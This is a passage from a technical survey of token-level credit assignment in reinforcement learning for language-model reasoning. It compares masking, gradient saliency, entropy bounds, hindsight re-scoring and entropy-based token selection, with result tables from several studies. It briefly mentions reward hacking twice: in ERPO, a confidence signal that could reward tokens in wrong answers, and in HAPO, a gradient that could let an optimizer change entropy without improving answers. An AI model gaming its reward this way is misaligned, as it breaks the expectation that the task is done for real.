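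This is a practical problem for agents, because the transcript may not show the state of websites and databases. In a mathematics solution, the text is almost the entire state, so feeding it back to the model restores nearly everything. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured what is lost. Inference software adds numbers in a different order when it processes a prefix all at once instead of generating it token by token, and the order also depends on which other requests it is processing. This slightly changes the rounding errors, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

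Matteson estimated the credit of chosen tokens by comparing them with their best alternatives on school-level word problems, at positions where the two leading tokens were close in probability. Most runs used four to sixteen continuations for each option, with the same random seeds every time. Excluding tokens whose estimates were always zero, two runs that both resumed from the model's saved internal state disagreed on whether the credit was positive, negative or zero for 9–23% of estimates. Re-feeding the text instead of resuming from the saved state increased disagreement by another 14 to 28 percentage points. Most of these changes were between zero and a non-zero value, and switches between positive and negative were rare.

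Average credit hardly changed between saved states and re-fed text, but the list of critical tokens did. Matteson used each method to select the tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5. The tokens on both lists made up 34% to 90% of all the tokens selected, depending on the model and settings. Software that fixes the order of the arithmetic removed the disagreement completely. It makes an estimate repeatable but no more precise, because an estimate from four continuations still has the same sampling error.

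### Masking a span

Masking avoids generating new text. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, replace a span $s$ of the reasoning $r$ with padding tokens and measure how the probability of the written answer $a$ changes:

$$D(s) = \log P(a \mid x, r_{-s}) - \log P(a \mid x, r)$$

Here $x$ is the problem and $r_{-s}$ is the reasoning with the span blanked out. A strongly negative $D$ means the answer depended on the span. Testing each span takes one forward pass, without generating any text. Testing every token would take 200 to 500 passes per response. Khandoga and colleagues instead use pattern matching to find up to ten spans, mainly calculations and sentences.

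They classed 10.9% of 13,737 spans as critical. Masking another 3.5% made the answer more probable. Chains of equations were 11 times as common among critical spans as among unimportant ones, while phrases such as "let x denote" were about a third as common. The researchers then trained three small models with DAPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and weighted tokens by the importance of their span. As controls they used random weights and inverted weights, which favoured the least important spans:

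| Model | Masking weights | Equal weights | Random weights | Inverted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.9 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

The order is what one would expect if the signal were real, and the inverted control is the most convincing evidence. However, the gains over equal weights are small, and with three runs per setting, only the gain for Qwen2.5-3B was statistically significant at the end of training.

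Masking also differs from sampling in that it leaves all the later text in place, so it measures how much the answer still depends on a span given everything written after it. If a later line repeats the result of a masked calculation, the answer remains probable and the calculation looks unimportant. Masking can also make a choice of method look unimportant. "Let x denote the number of apples" may have shaped the whole solution, but the answer can remain probable when that sentence is masked because the rest of the solution is still there.

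### Gradient saliency

A gradient can approximate the effect of masking for all tokens at once. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from the change in a reward model's score $R$ when a padding token replaces token $i$. Computing this exactly takes a forward pass per token. They approximate it as

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

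where $e_i$ is the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, and $e_\varnothing$ is the embedding of the padding token. One forward and one backward pass give the values for the entire response.

*GRAIL* needs no reward model. It uses the loss on the final answer, $L_{\text{ans}}$, which is the negative log-probability of the answer tokens, and scores each token by

$$s_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial L_{\text{ans}}}{\partial e_t} \odot e_t \right\rVert_2$$

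The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. Taking the length of the resulting vector discards the sign, so the score measures how sensitive the answer is to a token but not whether the token helped. Because a few tokens score orders of magnitude higher than the rest, the method takes the logarithms of the scores, standardizes them and clips the final weights.

Some scores need correcting by hand. The answer tokens tend to score low, so they get the maximum weight instead. The marker that opens the answer box can score high only because it is next to the answer, so it gets a neutral weight. Tokens after the answer score close to zero because they cannot affect the answer. They also get a neutral weight, since the model might otherwise become less certain about when to stop.

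Across five models and six mathematics benchmarks, *GRAIL* raised average accuracy by 3.6 points over GRPO, with gains between 2.6 and 4.3 points for each model. These gains are evidence that the training weights are useful, but only weak evidence that they fall on decisive tokens, since Meng and colleagues obtained similar gains from two opposite weightings. Gradient-based estimates of a token's importance can also be inaccurate, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the embedding. Replacing "plus" with "minus" is a large change, for which a straight-line approximation can be far off.

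### Entropy and probability margins

Token entropy is cheaper still, because the model computes the necessary probabilities anyway when it generates text. For next-token probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_V$ it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as probability spreads over more tokens. Wang and colleagues stress that it is a property of the position and does not depend on which token the model sampled there.

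The best theoretical argument for entropy comes from He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*. They prove that the mutual information between the next token $o_t$ and the outcome $r$, given the text so far $s_t$, cannot exceed the entropy:

$$I(o_t; r \mid s_t) \le H_t$$

Mutual information is the amount by which learning the outcome reduces uncertainty about the token. The reduction cannot be larger than the uncertainty that was there to begin with, which is the entropy. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the bound also limits the exact token advantage:

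$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_t^2\big] \le \tfrac{1}{2} H_t$$

The average is taken over the tokens the model might write at that position, and entropy is measured in nats, which use natural logarithms. At positions where entropy is close to zero, the model's choice of token therefore cannot matter much on average.

Entropy only sets an upper limit on a token's effect on the outcome, so a high-entropy token may have no effect. He and colleagues write that entropy is "not an estimator of token credit itself". A pass-or-fail outcome contains at most 0.69 nats of information, so an entropy above that level doesn't narrow the range of possible effects.

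The table below illustrates this with invented positions. The margin is the log-probability of the written token minus the average log-probability of its competitors. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) uses this measure alongside entropy.

| Position | Token written | Entropy | Margin | Exact advantage | Contrast with top alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
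| Four synonyms at 25% each, all equally successful | any of them | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "So" (80% success) and "but" (20% success), equally likely | "so" | 0.69 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.60 |
| Wrong sign at 99%, right sign at 1% | wrong sign | 0.06 | +4.6 | −0.01 | −1 |
| Right sign at 99%, wrong sign at 1% | wrong sign | 0.06 | −4.6 | −0.99 | −1 |

Entropy ranks the choice between synonyms above the real fork. It also gives both sign errors the same low score, although the model makes one habitually and the other is a rare slip that ruins a solution about to succeed. The rare slip is consistent with the bound because the bound applies to the average over all the tokens the model might have written.

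The margin does pick out the rare slip, because it depends on which token the model drew. It cannot distinguish the synonyms from the fork, and it makes a confident habitual error look safe. It also doesn't reflect the number of alternatives: two tokens at 50% and twenty tokens at 5% both give a margin of zero, though the entropies are 0.69 and 3.0. Some training methods nevertheless use margins as weights.

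*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) analyses the synonym problem in general terms. It separates the part of entropy that concerns content from the remainder and proves that the two rankings can disagree completely. A set of positions can exist in which the half with the highest total entropy and the half with the highest content entropy have no position in common. This is a statement about what is possible. For a typical case, the paper gives a formula that applies if the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The chance that they rank a random pair of positions in opposite order is then

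$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin \rho$$

Even at a correlation of 0.8, total entropy puts about one pair in five in the wrong order.

### Showing the model the answer

A different approach is to ask how the model's predictions would change if it knew the result. Suppose one could condition the next-token distribution on success. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each token would change by the factor

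$$\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)} = \frac{V_t}{V_{t-1}}$$

and, conditional on failure, by $(1-V_t)/(1-V_{t-1})$. These ratios would reveal the token's credit directly. They also always point in opposite directions: a token that becomes more likely given success becomes less likely given failure. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* treats this kind of ratio as the ideal signal but notes that computing it would require sampled continuations or an additional model.

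A substitute that needs only one additional forward pass is to put the outcome, the correct answer or a reference solution into the prompt and have the same model re-score the finished response. This works only if the added text changes the model's token probabilities roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes.

He, Wu and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, using 400 responses to 100 mathematics questions. They re-scored each response under two prompts, one that declared the solution correct and praised it extravagantly, and one that declared it wrong and condemned it just as strongly. The probabilities of 82–85% of tokens barely changed under either prompt, while those of about 8–10% changed noticeably under both. Of the tokens that shifted under both, 91–96% shifted in the same direction, although Bayes' rule allows none to do so. Across the whole vocabulary, about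 58% of the combined shift was common to the two prompts. Three other pairs of prompts, including correct and incorrect reference solutions, led to the same conclusions, so the exaggerated wording cannot explain the results.

The largest shifts often fell on words such as "But", "So", "Therefore" and "Wait", which He, Wu and Wang describe as easily replaced surface wording. The tokens that stayed stable were mainly digits, equals signs and plus signs. The researchers conclude that the shift measures sensitivity to the prompt rather than contribution to the answer. Their method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation (CSCR), gives the most sensitive tokens less credit and rescales the rest to keep the total the same. It outperformed GRPO on long mathematics problems.

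The finding about direction is solid, but the one about surface wording is open to dispute because He, Wu and Wang sorted tokens by type and did not swap them and sample continuations to test their effect. "Wait" may be purely stylistic, or it may begin the check that catches an error. A small shift on a digit also doesn't show that the reasoning depends on that digit, because after "23 + 45 =" the next token is almost certain, whatever outcome the prompt states.

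Unlike CSCR, the method in *Learning from Own Solutions* (Shan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most credit to the positions whose predictions shift furthest. It shows the model one of its own correct solutions to the same problem, then re-scores its other responses to measure the shifts. The method beat GRPO by 8.1% on average over five benchmarks in mathematics, programming and agent tasks. A worked solution contains far more information than a verdict, which may explain why large shifts are useful here but not in CSCR. No direct comparison on the same model and data has settled the matter.

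These methods all use the reward, not the re-scored probabilities, to decide whether a token gains or loses probability. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested the alternative in *Self-Distilled RLVR* by training a model to imitate the predictions it made after seeing a reference solution. Accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 training steps and then declined, while the model increasingly referred to a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt. Their own method uses the outcome reward to set the direction of each update and the re-scored probabilities to set only its size.

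### Entropy compared with measured effects

Checking whether entropy identifies decisive tokens requires a measured effect to compare it with. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) obtains one by banning a single token from a model's vocabulary and recording the change in accuracy on a benchmark. A token counts as important if accuracy falls by at least one percentage point. Because such tokens are rare, the search covered 200 candidates. This test cannot check entropy directly, because it measures the effect of removing a word everywhere, while entropy is measured at each position. If "therefore" is banned, the model may use "so" instead with little loss of accuracy, even if one particular "therefore" was decisive.

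Forcing a token at a chosen position avoids that problem, and doing so at the start of a response shows that a token's probability is a poor guide to its effect on accuracy. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin with each of their 20 most probable first tokens. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the top token was roughly a thousand to ten million times as probable as the twentieth, yet accuracy differed by at most 6.3 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the top token was 14 million times as probable, and accuracy differed by 2.2 points.

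The evidence suggests that entropy works better as a filter than as a score. According to *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most tokens that help plan a solution are among the 30% with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens help with planning, and many of the others are variations in phrasing. This study classified tokens by function and did not measure their effect. When Cheng and colleagues measured effects, the gap between boosted and suppressed tokens was widest at high entropy. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus in the literature on whether high entropy marks real forks or only uncertainty.

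A token's position in the response also matters. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* found high entropy at the beginning and end of responses. Replacing high-entropy tokens near the beginning with their most probable alternatives changed accuracy considerably, while doing the same near the end hardly changed it. Yet in training, extra credit for late tokens improved accuracy more than extra credit for early ones. The models given late credit also wrote longer responses, averaging 1,146 tokens against 904, and the additional reasoning may account for the gain. A token's measured effect on one answer therefore does not reliably predict how much a model gains from training on it.

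## Is training on a fifth of the tokens enough?

In the best-known use of entropy as a filter, Wang and colleagues train only on the 20% of tokens where the model is least certain what comes next. Their models with 14 and 32 billion parameters did better this way than when trained on all tokens. In later experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters, the same filter brought no consistent gain, and training on a random fifth of the tokens worked nearly as well as training on the most uncertain fifth.

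### Where the model is uncertain

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer questions from AIME 2024 and 2025 and computed the entropy at more than a million tokens. The entropy was below 0.01 at about half of them and above 0.672, roughly the entropy of an even choice between two tokens, at only 20%.

The squared token advantage is bounded by half the entropy, which gives a reason to drop the half of tokens with the lowest entropy. At an entropy of 0.01, the choice of token typically changes the chance of success by at most 7 percentage points. At 0.672, the bound is 58 points, which adds no constraint because the typical change can't exceed 50 points when the outcome is pass or fail. The theory therefore offers little reason to drop the 30% of tokens between the lowest-entropy half and the highest-entropy fifth.

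To check that high-entropy tokens act as forks in the reasoning, Wang and colleagues varied the temperature, which makes the choice of token more random as it rises. They used one temperature for tokens with entropy above the 0.672 threshold and another for tokens below it. Lowering the temperature hurt AIME accuracy much more at high-entropy positions than elsewhere. Raising it gave far better results at high-entropy positions than elsewhere, where it could turn the text into nonsense.

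Arithmetic explains part of this asymmetry. Halving the temperature squares the odds between two tokens, so 99 to 1 becomes 9,801 to 1, and the model writes almost the same text as before. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, so 99 to 1 becomes about 10 to 1, and the model picks the unlikely token at about one in eleven such positions. The experiment shows where a model tolerates randomness, which is weaker evidence about which tokens decide the answer.

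### The masked update

The mask changes one thing in DAPO. A token in response $i$ gets the credit

$$c_t = \begin{cases} A_i & \text{if } H_t \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is recomputed for each batch so that 20% of its tokens pass. The loss still divides by the number of all tokens, so the remaining ones get no extra weight to compensate.

Because entropy is a property of the position, the mask keeps or drops all possible next tokens at a position together. The expected update at the kept positions is the same as under uniform credit. The model gets no direct signal at the dropped positions, even if it confidently makes a mistake there.

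| Model | Tokens in the loss | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | all | 33.3 | 25.4 | 53.7 | 4,022 |
| Qwen3-8B | top 20% | 34.6 | 26.3 | 54.2 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | all | 45.2 | 38.1 | 61.4 | 4,752 |
| Qwen3-14B | top 20% | 50.4 | 42.9 | 64.4 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | all | 55.8 | 45.6 | 66.6 | 5,849 |
| Qwen3-32B | top 20% | 63.5 | 56.7 | 70.7 | 7,227 |

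The gain grows with model size but is uneven across benchmarks. At 32B, the two AIME competitions account for three quarters of the average improvement, and the 11-point gain on AIME 2025 equals about three of its 30 problems. The masked models also wrote responses 24% to 61% longer, and the extra reasoning may explain some of the gain. When Wang and colleagues raised the 32B model's length limit from 20,480 to 29,696 tokens and continued training, its AIME 2024 score rose further, to 68.1.

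The 8B model did about equally well when trained on the 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens with the highest entropy. The larger models did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%, and clearly worse with all tokens. Training the 8B model on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy lowered accuracy substantially.

Wang and colleagues conclude that high-entropy tokens drive nearly all of the improvement from RLVR. They suggest that the mask helps the model explore, because average entropy stayed highest with the top 20%. They also suggest that the 8B model lacks the capacity to benefit. But they report no repeated training runs, and they did not train on a random 20% of tokens, so it is unclear whether the choice of tokens matters or any 20% would work as well.

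### A random fifth

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this control on Qwen3-8B-Base in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*. Training on a random 20% of tokens gave a final accuracy of 42.60%, which is 97.8% of the 43.55% reached by training on all tokens. The share of the improvement retained must be somewhat lower, because the model already solved some problems before this training. If it had started at 20%, for example, the share would be 96%.

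This experiment used 40% of the training data and only some of the benchmark questions. Li and colleagues also tested the entropy mask in a separate comparison that used the full data. The ± values give the spread over repeated runs.

| Tokens in the loss | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83 | 34.24 | 25.69 | 71.80 | 34.39 ± 0.47 |
| Top 20% by entropy | 1.84 | 33.67 | 27.47 | 74.41 | 34.35 ± 1.14 |
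| Random 20% | 8.12 | 32.83 | 22.94 | 70.91 | 33.70 ± 0.71 |

The entropy mask averages 0.65 points higher than the random mask, but this gap is smaller than the entropy mask's spread between runs. On AIME, where Wang and colleagues found their largest gains, the entropy mask scored lowest and the random mask highest.

A random mask works because it is a small sample of a very large set. Let $T$ be the number of tokens, $p$ the share kept, and $\bar V$ the mean squared length of a token's gradient. The average gradient of the kept tokens has approximately the right expected value, and its expected squared error is about

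$$\frac{1-p}{p\,T}\,\bar V$$

For $p = 0.2$ this is $4\bar V/T$. Suppose a batch has 100,000 tokens and $\bar V$ is 10,000 times the squared length of the full gradient. The squared error is then 0.4 times that squared length. The cosine similarity between the sampled and full gradients is about 0.85, so the update is noisier but points in much the same direction.

Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, tested training on a random half of the tokens, with five runs per setting. They divided each kept token's loss by its probability of being kept, which makes the expected update equal to that of the full set. On Qwen3-8B, the random half and the full set both scored 76.8% on MATH, while on AIME 2024 the random half scored 24.5% and the full set 25.7%. The result is less clear for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its MATH scores were also equal, but on AIME 2024 the random half scored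 19.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±6.6 points, against 25.9% for the full set.

The correction works only if every token has some chance of staying in the loss. When Sang and colleagues always kept the first half of each response, MATH accuracy on Qwen3-8B fell to 63.3%. Li and colleagues kept only the first 20%, and accuracy stayed near zero. Training on the start of a response alone is not enough, even though RLVR changes predictions most there.

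High-entropy tokens may still carry most of the useful signal, despite the result of the random control. A random fifth of all tokens includes about a fifth of the high-entropy ones, or 4% of all tokens, and those may produce most of the benefit. But the control does remove the evidence that concentrating on high-entropy tokens helps an 8B model. A sharper test would be to train on only a random fifth of the high-entropy tokens. If the other tokens contribute nothing, this should work as well as training on a random fifth of all tokens. None of these studies tried it.

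Masking four fifths of the tokens does not cut training time and memory by four fifths, because the model must still generate every token and process it as context for later ones. On Qwen3-8B, Sang and colleagues' random mask saved neither memory nor time. When they instead cut each response off at a random point and reweighted the remaining tokens, peak memory fell by 18% and training time, excluding generation, fell by 29%, with similar accuracy.

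### The entropy mask on smaller models

Two other papers from 2026 used the top-20% mask as a baseline for their own methods. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, trained Qwen2.5 models, and Lv, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *GMTS*, trained the mathematical variant, Qwen2.5-Math. Each used a single random seed. The scores are averages over several mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Algorithm | Length limit | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy |
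|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 4,096 | 12.15 | 11.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 4,096 | 18.53 | 17.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 4,096 | 29.05 | 29.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO | 2,048 | 38.81 | 39.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DAPO | 2,048 | 41.06 | 40.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 2,048 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | 2,048 | 48.47 | 48.81 |

Lv, Zhang and Zhang made eight more comparisons, on programming and commonsense questions. Across all twelve of their comparisons, the mask did better in six and worse in six, and scored 0.3 points lower on average. Training on a fifth of the tokens is therefore roughly enough for these models, but shows no sign of a benefit.

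Twenty percent isn't a special value in these experiments. With DAPO, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 41.0 when trained on the top 50% of tokens, about the same as when trained on all of them, and 37.9 when trained on the top 10%. *TIP* (2026) describes a similar pattern in distillation, where a small model learns to match a larger model's predictions on text the small model generated. Training on the highest-entropy half of the tokens matched or beat full training on most benchmarks, while training on smaller shares often scored below full training.

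Training on low-entropy tokens also worked better here than Wang and colleagues' conclusion would suggest. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 13.0 before training. Training on the bottom 80% of tokens by entropy raised this to 35.8, which is 81% of the improvement from training on all tokens. Training on the top 20% achieved 96% of it. The two sets don't overlap, so most of the improvement is available from either, though some of it may be simple to learn, such as how to present the answer.

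Tokens below some level of entropy are probably not useful to train on. When Li and colleagues trained on the 20% of tokens with the lowest entropy, accuracy stayed near zero on most benchmarks and responses shrank to almost nothing. The useful tokens in the bottom 80% are therefore probably in the middle of the entropy range, where the bound on token advantage gave no reason to discard any.

Both papers report that a different selection rule beats training on all tokens. Lv, Zhang and Zhang multiply each token's entropy by the size of its advantage and train on the top 20%. This outperformed training on all tokens in all twelve comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. However, the rule partly selects responses as well as tokens. If two of eight responses are correct, the advantages of the correct ones are three times as large in magnitude as those of the wrong ones, so tokens in correct responses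 need only a third of the entropy to be selected.

Lv, Zheng and colleagues instead compare how surprising each written token was with how surprising a token at that position is on average, and drop tokens that were far above or below that average. This raised scores by an average of 2.5 points across the three model sizes, but they used a different cutoff for each size. Using any one of the tested cutoffs for all three sizes would have raised the average by about 1.2 or 1.3 points.

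Gains like these are credible only if the baseline is sound. In *Beyond Entropy* (2026), a 1.5B model trained on school-level word problems scored 57.5% using all tokens and 66.2% using only the 10% whose predictions differed most from the group's average. Training on the other 90% gave 60.6%, also better than using all tokens. When a subset and its complement both beat the full set, the full-set run was probably weak or unlucky.

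### Selecting tokens by attention

Li and colleagues were mainly interested in a different quantity, attention entropy. To predict a token, each layer of the model draws information from earlier positions and gives each of them a weight. The weights add up to 1, so they have an entropy too. For a token with $N_t$ visible positions and attention weights $a_{t,j}$, the normalized version is

$$\tilde H_t = -\frac{1}{\log N_t}\sum_{j=1}^{N_t} a_{t,j}\log a_{t,j}$$

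It is 0 if all the attention goes to one position and 1 if it is spread evenly over all the visible positions. With 1,000 visible positions, attention spread evenly over ten of them gives 1/3.

Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, while attention entropy measures how widely it spreads its attention. Across nearly 98,000 tokens, the correlation between the two was only −0.19. "Wait" and "Maybe" tended to combine an uncertain prediction with concentrated attention, while words such as "divide" and "minus" were predictable but had attention spread over many positions.

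Li and colleagues trained eight models on only the 20% of tokens with the most diffuse attention. Five collapsed, on average around step 22, and ended up writing very short responses. The other three averaged 12.3% on AIME, compared with 5.8% for training on all tokens.

This comparison is unfair because it leaves out the failed runs on only one side. Someone choosing this method would not know in advance which runs would fail. Over all eight runs, the average across the four benchmarks was 22.1, far below the 34.4 for all tokens. The surviving runs' lead on AIME is also only about two problems out of 30. Li and colleagues treat that lead as a hint that these tokens contain useful signal, and they recommend soft weights over a hard mask.

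Training on the fifth of tokens with the most concentrated attention was safe but averaged only 31.7, two points less than training on a random fifth. Gradient measurements fit this ranking, since the update from a random subset stayed closest to the full update throughout training. Attention entropy identifies tokens that behave differently in training, but training on either extreme was no better than training on a random fifth.

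### What could reconcile the studies

The results at 8B differ little. Wang and colleagues found a gain of 0.5 points, and Li and colleagues found a loss of 0.04 points. The disagreement is about whether the gains of 3.0 points at 14B and 4.1 points at 32B are real and come from choosing high-entropy tokens. None of the later studies trained a masked model above 8B.

The length limit may explain the opposite results on AIME. Wang and colleagues allowed 20,480 tokens, and their masked 8B model used 9,494 on average for AIME 2024, compared with 6,885 without the mask. Li and colleagues allowed only 8,192 and penalized overlong responses. If the mask made their model write longer solutions too, the limit would have cut off more of them. The limits of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens in the other two papers leave even less room for extra reasoning.

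Li and colleagues' models also improved much less on AIME, reaching 5.8% when trained on all tokens, while Wang and colleagues reached 33.3% on AIME 2024 from the same base model. Stricter answer matching may account for part of the gap. If the mask helps by preserving exploration, its benefit might appear only in longer or more successful training runs.

Optimizer settings could also matter. GRPO and DAPO leave a token out of the gradient once its probability has moved too far from what it was when the response was sampled. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) shows that this happens more often to unlikely tokens, and that making more updates per batch of responses can reverse which tokens dominate the gradient. The number of updates cannot explain why Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues got different results, since both made 16 per batch. But Lv, Zhang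 and Zhang made only one per batch in their mathematics runs on the 1.5B and 7B models, with a learning rate 30 times as high.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the larger gains of 3.0 and 4.1 points. Li and colleagues' averages varied by about 0.5 to 1.1 points between runs, though larger models may vary more. The gains could still come from a weak baseline, because Wang and colleagues note that the mask made training the 32B model more stable. Repeated 32B runs with a random 20% mask and the original length limit would show whether the gain depends on selecting high-entropy tokens.

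## What changes when tokens are weighted unequally?

Unequal weights change how much each position contributes to an update, and can also change what the model learns there, depending on what determines the weight. If the weight depends only on the text so far, the update at that position still points towards higher reward. If it depends on which token the model wrote next, the update can lower the expected reward, even when the weighting favours a good token. Reported gains from weighting tokens range from roughly 1 to 10 points over uniform credit. Many of the smaller gains are within the variation between training runs, and the largest come with much longer answers.

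### When a weight turns the update around

Consider a single position. Let $p_k$ be the probability of next token $k$, $A_k$ its exact advantage, and $w_k$ the weight it gets if the model writes it. Averaged over the tokens the model might write, a unit step changes the logit of token $j$ (its score before conversion to a probability) by

$$\Delta z_j = p_j\Big(w_j A_j - \sum_k p_k w_k A_k\Big)$$

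To first order, the expected reward then changes by $\sum_j p_j A_j \Delta z_j$.

If every next token has the same weight $w$, the inner sum is zero, because the exact advantages average to zero. What remains is $w\,p_j A_j$, the ordinary update multiplied by $w$. Weights that differ between the next tokens can do worse, as this invented position shows:

| Next token | Probability | Exact advantage | Logit change, all tokens | Logit change, third token only |
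|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | +0.05 | +0.040 | −0.008 |
| Second | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.050 | −0.001 |
| Third | 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.010 | +0.009 |

Training on all three tokens raises the expected reward by 0.0042 per unit step. Training only on the third, which is the best, lowers it by 0.00018. The probability the third token gains comes mostly from the first token, which is common and good, and hardly at all from the second, which is bad. If training continued long enough, the model would still settle on the third token, but its expected reward would fall first.

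Many methods also let the weight depend on whether the response succeeded. Suppose that a token at this position gets credit $c_+$ after a success and $-c_-$ after a failure. A token that leads to success with probability $Q_k$ then receives on average

$$Q_k c_+ - (1 - Q_k)\,c_- = (c_+ + c_-)\,Q_k - c_-$$

The last term is the same for every next token and drops out of the expected update. This leaves the ordinary update multiplied by $c_+ + c_-$, so treating successes and failures differently does not reverse the update's direction either.

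Weighting tokens unequally can reverse the direction of a parameter update, because all positions share the model's parameters. If one position pushes a parameter by +3 and another by −1, uniform credit moves it by +2. With a weight of 0.2 on the first position and 1 on the second, it moves by −0.4. Weights that are harmless at each position on its own can therefore change the outcome of training.

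### HAPO: slightly more credit where the model is uncertain

He et al. proved that entropy limits how much a token can matter on average, and they also tested which tokens are worth training on. They divided the tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses into four groups, by whether the response was correct and whether the token's entropy was above average. They trained on one group at a time, with two runs for each. In correct responses, training on low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps as training on high-entropy tokens to reach the same AIME 2024 accuracy. In wrong responses, training on high-entropy tokens converged faster and reached higher accuracy than training on low-entropy tokens.

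Their method, Hindsight-Aware Policy Optimization (HAPO), turns this finding into a mild adjustment of GRPO. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the mean and standard deviation of token entropy in the group of responses, the credit is

$$c_t = A + \alpha\,\text{sign}(A)\,C_t, \qquad C_t = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{H_t - \mu}{\sigma},\, -\frac{|A|}{\varphi},\, \frac{|A|}{\varphi}\Big)$$

He and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\varphi = 2$. For an advantage of 1, $C_t$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the credit is between 0.9 and 1.1. Within a response, no token counts more than 1.22 times as much as another. In a wrong response, the formula increases the penalty on uncertain tokens and reduces it on confident ones.

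The clipping keeps the sign of the advantage. Without it, a strong adjustment could penalize ordinary steps in correct solutions. If seven of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.38. With $\alpha = 1$ and no clipping, a token half a standard deviation below the mean entropy would get an advantage of 0.38 − 0.5 = −0.12, and the model would become less likely to write that token merely because its entropy was low.

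Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ERPO*, use the sign of the response's advantage for a related purpose. Their credit includes a signal that grows as the model becomes more confident in a token than a frozen reference copy is. On its own, this signal would also reward confident tokens in wrong answers. Yu and colleagues describe this as a form of reward hacking, so they multiply the signal by the advantage's sign. A token's credit can still differ in sign from the advantage, because the signal is standardized, which makes it negative for tokens with below-average gains in confidence.

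HAPO also treats $C_t$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. If the gradient flowed through the weight, the optimizer could increase the objective by changing entropy directly, making the model less certain in correct responses and more certain in wrong ones, whether or not the answers improved.

He and colleagues compared HAPO with other methods on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | Top 20% by entropy | Best other entropy method | HAPO |
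|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.8 | 47.2 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 48.6 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-8k | 53.9 | 55.1 | 53.7 | 56.5 | 57.0 |

DAPO is a fairer baseline than GRPO because HAPO, like DAPO, lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. HAPO leads DAPO by 1.4 points on the 7B model and 1.9 on the 1.5B model, but He and colleagues give no spread between runs for either. Their test of different values of $\alpha$ suggests the 7B lead is close to the noise. The average scores show no clear trend: 48.0 at 0.1, 48.6 at 0.2, 47.3 at 0.3, 47.8 at 0.4, 47.1 at 0.5 and 47.6 at 1. The five settings other than 0.2 average 47.6, only 0.4 points above DAPO. HAPO's 1.5B model also wrote 33% more tokens than DAPO's on MATH and 44% more on OlympiadBench.

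### MCPO: a smaller penalty where the model is uncertain

In wrong responses, the method in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* does the opposite. Margin-Credit Policy Optimization (MCPO) measures uncertainty by the gap $M$ between the probabilities of the two most likely next tokens. This gap depends only on the position, unlike margins that compare the written token with its competitors. MCPO converts it to a score

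$$h_t = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{0.9 - M_t}{0.6},\, 0,\, 1\Big)$$

and multiplies the response's advantage by $4^{h_t}$ if the advantage is positive or $4^{-h_t}$ if it is negative. It then divides by the average of these factors over the response. The paper illustrates the rule with three tokens:

| Gap $M$ | Score $h$ | Credit for an advantage of +1 | Credit for an advantage of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
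| 0.98 | 0 | +0.43 | −1.71 |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | +0.86 | −0.86 |
| 0.20 | 1 | +1.71 | −0.43 |

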